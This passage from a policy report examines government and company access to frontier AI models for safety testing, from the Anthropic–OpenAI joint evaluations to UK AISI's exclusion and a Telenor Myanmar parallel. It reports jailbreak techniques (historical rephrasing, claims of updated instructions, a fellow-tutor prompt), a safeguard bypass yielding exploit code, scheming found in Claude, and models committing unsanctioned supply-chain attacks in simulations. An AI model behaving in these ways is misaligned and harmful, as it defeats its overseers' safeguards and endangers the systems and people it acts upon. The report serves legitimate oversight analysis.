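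Developers can avoid this difficulty by publishing their tests, so that a company can run a competitor's tests on its own models without giving the competitor an account. Bowman and colleagues expect closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, partly because these take so much organising, and describe openly released test materials as easier to extend to more developers. But a company that runs the tests itself is assessing its own models, a weakness that outside testing is meant to correct.

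### What each company kept

Closing OpenAI's account could not recover the transcripts OpenAI already had. Anthropic's misuse scores alone draw on about 1,250 long conversations, and the companies have not announced any agreement to delete transcripts. Both companies published excerpts, and after 27 August many of the most useful findings were available to anyone.

These findings described Claude's weak points in fair detail. OpenAI reported that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were most vulnerable to requests that rephrased a harmful question as one about the past. In the tutor test, Sonnet 4 tended to accept a claim that its instructions had been updated during the conversation, while o3 was more likely to give in to appeals to authority or kindness. OpenAI printed in full the most effective prompt, which defeated all but one of the models. In it, the user calmly claims to be a fellow tutor evaluating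 the model's teaching.

Anthropic learned comparable things about OpenAI's models. For example, once its researchers had added suitable operator instructions, they often needed only a simple, direct request to get GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 to help with serious crimes. They removed the dangerous details from the published examples but presumably still have the originals.

The tests could also reveal information to the company being tested, because OpenAI had to send its prompts to Anthropic's systems to test Claude, and Anthropic had to send its own to OpenAI's. Neither company has publicly said whether it kept the other's prompts. A developer that kept them could train its next model to pass those prompts, which would make a repeat of the test less informative. Both companies had already published some of their methods, so this risk applies mainly to unpublished prompts and scenarios.

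### What the newer models changed

By the time the findings appeared, both companies had released newer models. OpenAI said GPT-5 had improved substantially on sycophancy, false statements and resistance to misuse. Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.1 showed significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports these claims by the companies about their own models, but the joint exercise could not confirm them because it did not cover GPT-5 or Opus 4.1.

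If the claims are right, the exact failure rates were outdated as a guide to the companies' latest models within weeks. This probably happened faster for OpenAI's models than for Anthropic's, since Anthropic's updates after the exercise, as Bowman and colleagues acknowledge, changed less than GPT-5 did. OpenAI could therefore expect more of what it knew about Opus 4 to apply to Opus 4.1. Anyone still using the older models would remain exposed to the published weaknesses.

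Test methods last longer because a tester can apply them to a new model and get new results. OpenAI had designed almost all of its scheming environments to catch its own smaller reasoning models, especially o3-mini from early 2025, yet the environments also revealed scheming in Claude. OpenAI kept its methods when Anthropic closed its account, but it needed an account to use them on the next Claude.

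### Learning from collected outputs

A company can also use a competitor's answers as training data. In distillation, developers collect a stronger model's answers to many prompts and train another model to produce similar ones. The technique is often legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The objection is to distilling another company's model without permission.

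If the original developer closes the account used to collect the answers, it prevents further collection through that account. The second model keeps the abilities it gained, because training has changed its weights and it no longer needs the original model. Deleting the stored answers would not remove those abilities either. The second model's developer would have to withdraw the model or retrain it without the answers.

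In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs. In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*).

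These figures come from a company that competes with the developers it accuses. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic has consistently supported export restrictions to slow China's progress in AI. In its quoted complaint about OpenAI in August 2025, Anthropic did not allege this kind of copying. The joint tests would also have provided poor material for it, because they mostly recorded how Claude behaved under attack or in contrived situations and showed much less of how it solves ordinary problems.

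Revoking access still hinders a company that is copying a model, because without answers from the newest version it would fall behind as the model improved. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. But closing accounts one at a time does little against an operator with thousands of them. Anthropic says a single network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the requests it used for copying with ordinary ones.

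Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data copiers obtain by around 90 to 99%. Those methods can protect Claude's future answers, but Anthropic cannot remove what another company's model has already learned from past ones.

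## An ally cut off and readmitted: the UK AI Security Institute in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend every foreign national's access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. UK AISI had tested both before their release, but the order applied to it as to any other foreign body. In September the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them, but it dropped the request in October. Britain was a US ally throughout, and the reasons US officials gave did not concern the institute's conduct.

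### The June directive

Anthropic had released the two models, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. It offered Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, to the general public. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending software against cyberattacks.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to Tech Policy Press.

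Anthropic considers the finding minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried could produce the same exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted its product back on sale, so the results are not independent evidence.

The order was an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes applying export controls to both AI models and providing access to them as unprecedented. The letter also covered "deemed exports", in which giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it. According to ChinaTalk, the Biden administration had exempted most emerging technologies from the deemed-export rule because of its effect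 on American business.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including the Americans the order did not cover. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

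Access returned in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). These were US organisations. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, according to DW, which cites a letter that Reuters saw. Anthropic had already trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

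When the dispute ended, Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and computing power for their tests. It made no such promises to foreign institutes.

### Export control as a way to revoke access

The developer decided whether to close the channel in the cases of dismissal and sale, but here the decision was made by a government that was not party to the arrangement between Anthropic and UK AISI. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

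An export control restricts access by nationality, regardless of its purpose. According to Anthropic's summary, the directive covered the company's own foreign employees and made no exception for safety work. A Canadian researcher testing Fable 5's safeguards in San Francisco would have needed a licence to continue, while an American colleague in sales would not have. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that the ban covered foreign staff at other US companies and cyber defenders in partner countries. Anthropic's two statements do not include the number of employees affected or describe what happened to their safety work.

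UK AISI had finished its pre-release tests by then. A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had used its early access to identify risks, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the institute would have needed a licence to check whether Anthropic's new classifier worked. Its US counterpart, CAISI, tested the classifier, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic's account of the repair mentions no foreign tester.

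The order was too broad for its purpose. If the concern was that foreign attackers might exploit a weakness in Fable 5, cutting off the foreign experts who look for such weaknesses did nothing to reduce that risk.

### The September request

After June, Washington relied on requests instead of orders. Two White House offices made the first request while the June controls were still in force, asking OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). A White House official later described company participation as voluntary. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* casts doubt on this, because the companies had just seen what the government could do to Anthropic.

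On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). All of those partners were American. Anthropic left UK AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

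The story then came out in pieces, and some of it rests on better evidence than the rest.

| Claim | Who reported it | What officials or companies said |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | Financial Times, early September | The institute's director acknowledged it in a letter to a parliamentary committee |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute until US tests were complete | Politico, 24 September | A US official explained the policy to Politico; a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg |
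| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | Politico, as an apparent link; later LBC, as fact | Anthropic declined to comment |
| Washington dropped the request | The Telegraph, 11 October | The UK's AI minister announced continued access on 12 October; the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters |

Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which was also one of the two offices behind the GPT-5.6 request. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Politico wrote that the White House had "asked" the companies, while Bloomberg later wrote that the administration had "told" them. The difference matters legally because a company may refuse a request, but Anthropic had reason to treat the two alike after losing its best products for over two weeks in June.

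The connection between the request and Mythos 5.1 is the least well supported. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners, which suggests that the government had some say over who received the model. But the reports do not give the request's date, so it may have come after the launch.

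The US official told Politico that the policy "with every new frontier model" had been for US authorities to review it first. Yet OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, as the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, noted in his letter. Both can be true if US authorities had finished reviewing Astra by then. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* treats the episode as a second refusal by Anthropic, which had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, but neither company confirmed this.

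### The reversal in October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October, according to Rozen at Reuters, that US developers could again give the institute early access without conflict with the administration. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said in a speech that Britain had worked closely with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release.

Accounts differ on why the UK regained access. The Telegraph credited lobbying by Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers had spoken with technology executives, according to the Bloomberg report that NDTV Profit republished. The two explanations are compatible, but it is unclear from either whether Britain offered Washington anything in exchange.

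The governments have not published terms, so it is unclear whether US authorities still test first, how long the institute gets with each model, and whether Anthropic then supplied Mythos 5.1.

Bloomberg pressed Narayan on how long the arrangement would last. He was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, but said that anyone who relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as a careful answer. The caution was justified, because Washington had withdrawn a request without giving up any legal power. It can make the same request again, and the Commerce Department can send another letter like the one in June.

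By December the institute was again publishing results on OpenAI's newest models. It had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with unusually strong defences, and tested whether models could take over the network's research systems. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models ran with their safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers cannot arrange, so the institute evidently still had special access at OpenAI.

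The December results do not show whether Anthropic has also resumed. The institute's tests of other companies' models on Zero Energy are still only planned, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

### What the institute kept

The September request affected only part of one layer of access. It kept the institute from getting models it had not yet received. None of the reports mentions a demand to return files, delete results or stop work on models the institute already had.

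UK AISI kept publishing after Politico's story. Four days later, on 28 September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the real targets will later install. On 1 October the institute described security changes to its own testing. It has also released a free tool, usable by anyone on any model, that helps evaluators decide when they have run a test enough times.

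The institute's staff and methods were also unaffected. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, with help from the US security company SpecterOps. If it began in the summer, some of that work took place while its access was in doubt. A testing body can prepare for a model it has not seen and start testing quickly once the model arrives.

But it cannot tell whether the test is any good. The institute had designed Zero Energy as its hardest range yet, and a new model solved it on the first attempt. If the institute could have tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, it would have had reason to think that current AI could not successfully attack networks defended like this one. Its results would have been accurate for older models but would have misled anyone planning defences against new ones.

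The December test used a simulated network with no human defenders or cloud services, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. These conditions limit how far the result applies to real companies, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failures still show how quickly results changed between models.

### What testing lost, and whether anyone replaced it

For about six weeks, from the release of Mythos 5.1 to Narayan's announcement, the British government had no tests of its own on one of the most capable cyber models. According to De Zoete's letter, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model at its release. Other countries' institutes therefore could not test it in Britain's place.

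The main harm was probably the loss of early warning. When Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April, the institute found in tests that the model was substantially better at cyberattacks than any it had assessed before. The UK government cited this finding in an open letter to business leaders, along with the institute's estimate that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight. The institute also worked with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on advice to companies. Ministers could not base similar advice about Mythos 5.1 on British tests.

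The institute could still query Fable 5.1 like any other customer. If the two 5.1 models share an underlying model, as the two earlier ones did, it could have learned something about Mythos 5.1 this way. But Fable's safeguards are designed to block the tasks a cyber evaluator most wants to measure.

US authorities may have tested Mythos 5.1 thoroughly, which would have protected American systems, but British defenders could not necessarily have learned from the tests. Administration officials told CAISI earlier in the summer to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models internally and working with other government agencies. METR's team started work inside Anthropic only in October, to assess the company's risk management, so it was no substitute for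 a government body that advises British industry.

Other factors also limited the damage. Anthropic had given Mythos 5.1 only to vetted American organisations, so few people could have misused it, and the institute had tested OpenAI's most powerful model of the period. None of the reports describes an attack that an earlier British test would have prevented. The case would look worse if the request had stayed in force until Anthropic released a comparable model to the public.

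### The American case for testing first

The administration made the September request because it wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared a model with partners. This argument is coherent, since a model that can find unknown weaknesses in software is most dangerous before anyone has repaired them, and every additional body that holds a version without safeguards is another place from which it could leak. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, connects the June restrictions to a similar worry.

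UK AISI's own experience gives this some support. The institute published an incident report about unsanctioned behaviour by agents during one of its routine cyber tests, and its 1 October post acknowledges that it still has work to do on securing its evaluations. US officials did not publicly cite either document. A trustworthy ally can still have an accident with a dangerous model, as the American developers did this summer.

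Some people in Britain also defended the US government. One member of the House of Lords argued that it had acted urgently in June on a security flaw, using the legislation it had, and that it had no hidden agenda. He pointed out that American companies had lost access to the models too.

If the US tests first, the British institute may not see a model before release. The executive order of 2 June provides for thirty days of government access before release, and a developer could launch as soon as US authorities clear the model, before the institute's turn comes. British defenders also have systems to repair and need advance notice for the same reason American ones do. The US government could have met its stated aim by letting the institute start a week or two later and asking developers to delay the launch accordingly, or by sharing CAISI's results.

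### Dependence and unpublished criteria

British officials were already worried before September about losing access to the newest models. The Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reports. A South Korean official told MLex that US influence over the release of models such as Mythos had made the leading national safety institutes uneasy.

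One proposed remedy is for Britain to build its own model. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, told the Lords that the institute could lead a team to train one for millions of pounds instead of billions of dollars. The government prefers to invest in parts of the supply chain that other countries need, including £1.1 billion for AI hardware. A British model would give the country something to use if Washington cut it off again, but it would not replace the ability to examine Mythos, which UK AISI lost. Hardware that American developers depended on could help more, because Britain could bargain with it.

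Under the June executive order, a classified threshold determines which models the US government sees first. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* objects to this process, arguing that nobody outside the government can see the criteria and that an ally excluded under them has no recourse. It asks whether the government's access is limited to the capability under review, whether it ends on a fixed date, and whether anyone can revoke it. It also objects that "trusted partner" is a political label that doesn't specify what the partner may do with a model.

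American groups made a similar complaint. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, advocates asked President Trump to publish the framework for these reviews. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had seen a draft and commented on it, so the companies under review knew more about the rules than the public did.

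There are good reasons to classify part of such a framework. For example, an adversary could learn from a published threshold which capabilities worry the government most. RUSI acknowledges that national security matters to every country. It proposes only that governments publish what triggers a review and what a trusted partner must do to qualify, and that they make their access frameworks at least partly public. Under that proposal, UK AISI would at least have known in September whether it had been cut off for failing a requirement or only for being foreign.

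RUSI contrasts the American arrangement with the EU's AI Act, which gives the AI Office a published legal power to request information and evaluate general-purpose models. UK AISI has no such power and depends on voluntary agreements. In the Lords debate, a peer said the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The peer wanted Parliament to let the institute delay or prevent such launches in Britain.

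This power would give the institute more leverage over developers but would not override an American export control. If the US government forbade Anthropic to share a model and the British government required a test before sale, Anthropic could obey both only by keeping the model out of Britain. An agreement between the two governments could prevent this conflict, for example by guaranteeing the institute a minimum period of access to each model and advance notice before any suspension. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and hopes for a global agreement. Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in the technology.

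## A government that changes hands: the United States by election, Myanmar by coup

When a new government takes office, a public testing institute keeps its accounts with AI developers, because the developers gave access to the institute, not to the ministers in charge of it. The new leaders inherit the access, the earlier test results and the staff, and can use them for different purposes.

In the United States, the Trump administration inherited testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed under President Biden. It renegotiated them and added three more developers. No coup is publicly known to have transferred a government's access to AI models. The best available parallel concerns telephone records in Myanmar, where the army seized power in February 2021 and began demanding customer data from the Norwegian company Telenor.

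### The American testing agreements

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their new models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the agreements as memorandums of understanding, which are not legally binding. The institute belonged to NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and originated in an executive order Biden issued in 2023. SC Media reported that it was to look for safety risks and give the companies feedback on improving their models. The institute planned to prepare that feedback with its British counterpart.

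Trump revoked Biden's order when he took office in January 2025. According to the law firm Linklaters, the order had imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers. But the two companies' separate agreements with the institute stayed in place. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Observers expected it to shift from making AI safe to speeding up its development, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), but it kept testing models.

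In May 2026 the institute signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also disclosed that the institute had renegotiated its older partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

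In autumn 2026 it received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The change followed an order for officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

| | August 2024 | By November 2026 | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Finding and reducing safety risks | National-security testing, a view of international competition, a contact point for industry | The purposes that the renegotiated agreements allow |
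| Leadership | A director within NIST | The head of NIST as acting director; staff also report informally to a White House office | Who decides what to test and what to publish |
| Use of results | Feedback to developers, with British help planned | Feedback to developers; evaluators from across government; no new public reports on models | Who can see the results and how long the government keeps them |

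The purpose changed less abruptly than the new names suggest. The Biden administration set up the institute's taskforce of national-security experts in November 2024, and evaluators from across government now regularly give feedback through it. A developer that signed in 2024 could therefore have expected security agencies to take an interest in the results. It had less reason to expect that its tests would help the government understand "the state of international AI competition", which NIST now lists among the benefits.

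The material is sensitive. NIST says developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. NIST announced the agreements without publishing their texts and has not said whether the new terms also cover results from before the renegotiation.

### Who runs the institute

The institute's leadership changed several times within the same administration. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026 and was reportedly out after four days. Chris Fall succeeded him and resigned a few months later. The head of NIST has since run the institute in addition to his own job.

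Control also moved towards the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by *The Information*, this began in about April, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science and technology policy director Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the institute. In October the administration was planning to move three senior members of the institute to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

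In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, a copy of the agency's story, reports fears that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others expect the institute to gain influence and perhaps money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The institute had already stopped publishing its reports on models by August, so outsiders have no recent findings from which to judge whether anyone is influencing them.

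These moves gave developers no obvious moment to reconsider its access, because the institute kept its legal place in the Commerce Department while other officials gradually took over its direction. When a competitor buys an evaluation firm, by contrast, the sale has a date that a contract can refer to.

### Early access under the June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that gave government access a second basis, with a different agency in the deciding role. The order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is concerned mainly with cyberattacks. It works in three steps:

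1. Agencies develop a classified test of how capable a model is at cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government can help choose.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) overlooks the agreements NIST had announced four weeks earlier when it calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release. The NSA's role is new, however. In 2024 a developer dealt with a standards agency whose stated concern was safety. Under the order, an intelligence agency decides which models matter, and intelligence agencies can have their own uses for a model that is good at breaking into computers.

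The order partly addresses this concern by making access subject to confidentiality, security and intellectual-property protections, and to requirements on use and nondisclosure. It leaves the content of those requirements to a framework, which the White House finalised on 3 August. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or the starting date. It had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

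The order has no expiry date, so the next president will inherit the arrangement unless someone revokes it. It also creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court. A separate criminal statute forbids federal employees from disclosing trade secrets without authority, but it does little to control how agencies use a secret among themselves.

### Whether a developer could have withdrawn

OpenAI and Anthropic were formally free to withdraw from their 2024 agreements at any time. The agreements were not binding, and the June order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. A developer that distrusted the new administration could have stopped supplying models, but it could not have recovered the results of earlier evaluations.

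A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows the consequences a developer can face for refusing the government. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading developer to put models on classified government networks. It did not allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. When the Pentagon demanded that it permit "all lawful use", Anthropic refused.

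On 3 March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and forbade contractors to use them in Pentagon work.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In August a federal judge in California set aside one designation. The statute used for it concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and the judge found that a supplier enforcing its contract terms in good faith did not fit that description. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic had "manipulated" its product, within the meaning of the second statute, by training Claude to refuse certain tasks.

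The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). ETV Bharat also reports that the California judge found that the Pentagon illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. Other parts of the government may still use Claude.

This is indirect evidence about testing, because Anthropic had refused to let a customer use its product in certain ways but had not refused to let an evaluator examine a model. The appeals court's reasoning would not obviously apply to a developer that kept a model to itself. But the government has other ways to apply pressure, including the export controls it imposed on Anthropic's models in June.

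RUSI argues that a company that has recently received a supply-chain designation has little leverage to refuse "voluntary" access. Anthropic's conduct is consistent with this. A government spokesperson described its testing agreement as ongoing in May, while the Pentagon was removing Claude. But Anthropic had supported government testing since 2024, so it may have stayed because it wanted to. A developer that valued testing less might have given in to the same pressure, and outsiders would have trouble telling the two decisions apart.

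### Agreement, executive order and statute

The European Union's AI Act gives access powers to an institution, the European Commission. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if it needs to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can require access through an interface or other technical means, including to source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

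Each request must state its legal basis and purpose. Under Article 78, officials may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, must protect trade secrets, and must delete the data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for.

| Basis of access | Who can end or change it | Effect of a change of government | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement, as in the US in 2024 | Either side | The agency keeps its access; new leaders can renegotiate the terms | Yes, at some political risk |
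| Executive order, as in the US in June 2026 | The president | The order continues until a president revokes it | Yes, at some political risk |
| Statute, as in the EU | The legislature | The powers and their limits both continue | No; the Commission can impose fines |

The American case shows that weaker legal forms do not always disappear first. Biden's order imposed duties on developers, but Trump could revoke it alone and immediately. The non-binding agreements outlasted it because nobody had to defend them in public and both sides still found them useful. The government kept its access under those agreements, but no longer for the original purpose.

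A statute preserves purpose better. A new commissioner who wanted to use a developer's documents for industrial policy would have to get around Article 78 or persuade the European Parliament and the member states to amend it. Developers could also challenge the Commission in court. These protections are largely untested because the Commission could not enforce its powers over general-purpose models until August 2026.

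The drawback is that a developer cannot leave the AI Office's oversight while it sells in the EU, however much the Commission's leadership changes. RUSI reports that laboratories are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, may overcome that reluctance, but they would be just as effective if the office used its powers badly.

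Article 78 protects a developer only if officials obey it or a court can make them. Neither condition held in Myanmar after the coup.

### What the army inherited in Myanmar

Telenor, which is 54% owned by the Norwegian state, opened its Myanmar network in 2014, during a period of partial democracy. By 2021 it had more than 18 million customers there. Its records included names, addresses, identity numbers, bank accounts, call logs and phone locations, according to SOMO's *Myanmar customers sue Telenor for sharing private data with military*. SOMO is a Dutch research organisation that supports the people suing Telenor, and much of its account is allegations that no court has yet ruled on.

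The legal power to obtain these records also existed before the coup. Myanmar's 2013 Telecommunications Law let the government, in an emergency, order companies to intercept communications and hand over information. A 2017 privacy law barred officials from intercepting communications or demanding telephone records without a warrant or other official permission. Less than two weeks after taking power, the junta suspended that protection, while telephone companies still had a duty to cooperate.

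The army then regularly asked for data on people it suspected of opposing the coup. Telenor's local staff assessed the requests in writing. They were supposed to refer a request to headquarters in Norway if it had no legal basis or would infringe human rights. The claimants know of at least 1,253 phone numbers whose users' data the subsidiary handed over.

One number belonged to Zeya Thaw, a rapper and former lawmaker. The army requested his call logs on 31 October 2021. According to an internal assessment, disclosure would probably lead to his arrest, but the subsidiary told headquarters it would comply, and it did. Soldiers arrested him 18 days later, and the junta executed him in 2022.

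Prosecutors had already withdrawn a sedition charge against Aung Thu, an activist, when the army asked for his data. The subsidiary consulted headquarters and complied. Police arrested him again at the prison gate on the day of his release, and a court sentenced him to five years under terrorism laws. SOMO thinks the telephone data probably helped convict him, although he never saw the evidence.

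Telenor replied in 2025 that the law had obliged it to comply and that it had to protect its employees. The company said it had no real choice (Hallam, 2026, *Telenor faces lawsuit for giving Myanmar junta customer data*). The danger to staff was real, since the junta was arresting and killing opponents throughout the country. But that danger does not explain everything Telenor did or failed to do outside Myanmar.

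### Why leaving withdrew so little

Telenor announced in July 2021 that it would sell the subsidiary, and later said that pressure to activate interception equipment was one reason for leaving. In March 2022 it completed the sale to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment firm, and Shwe Byain Phyu, a Myanmar conglomerate with close links to the junta. The sale included the subsidiary's customer records and surveillance technology.

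The sale ended Telenor's involvement but not the state's access. The network, the records and most of the employees were in Myanmar, where the army could enforce its orders against any owner. The army also kept the data it had already collected. The sale even removed an obstacle, because Telenor's headquarters could have objected to a request, while a partner of the junta had little reason to.

Telenor could have left less behind by deleting records before the sale. One customer, Ko Ye, asked it to delete his, but it refused, according to SOMO's *The Telenor Myanmar scandal*. Deleting records on a large scale might have exposed employees to the same reprisals as refusing the military's requests. Collecting less information before the coup, or keeping it for a shorter time, would have been much safer.

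Norway's contact point for the OECD, a government body that handles complaints about how multinational companies behave abroad, came to a similar view. In July 2021, 474 organisations from Myanmar complained to it about Telenor. After mediation failed, it found in December 2025 that Telenor had breached the OECD's guidelines. According to SOMO's summary of the decision, *Telenor's role in severe human rights violations in Myanmar*, the company's risk assessments had not considered full military rule or how to leave responsibly if it came, and the company had avoided nearly every step that might have reduced the danger to customers.

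The lawsuit followed in April 2026 and demands €9,000 for each customer whose data Telenor shared, or about €11 million if each of the 1,253 known numbers belonged to a different person. Telenor considers the claim unlikely to succeed, according to Claims Journal (2026). In September a Norwegian court allowed the claimants to proceed as a group, and Telenor appealed in October. Even if the claimants win, they will be compensated almost five years after the disclosures at the earliest, and the junta will still have the data.

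An AI developer that let a foreign government test a model on the developer's own servers would be in a stronger position than Telenor, because it could close that government's accounts on the day of a coup. The new rulers would still inherit the testing institute's transcripts and reports and any copies of the model on government computers, and they could question the institute's staff.

If a coup happened in a developer's own country, the developer's position would be more like that of Telenor's local subsidiary than that of its headquarters. OpenAI and Anthropic have their offices, employees and much of their computing power in the United States, so they could not leave by selling a subsidiary, as Telenor did in Myanmar.

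### Access that expires or needs several approvals

A government's access could be set to lapse on a fixed date, or soon after any change of government, unless both sides renewed it. Under such a rule, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to decide in 2025 whether to accept the institute's new purpose. If the law had also required them to publish the renewed terms, outsiders could have compared them with the old ones. The developers would also have found it easier to object, because letting an agreement expire is less provocative than cancelling it.

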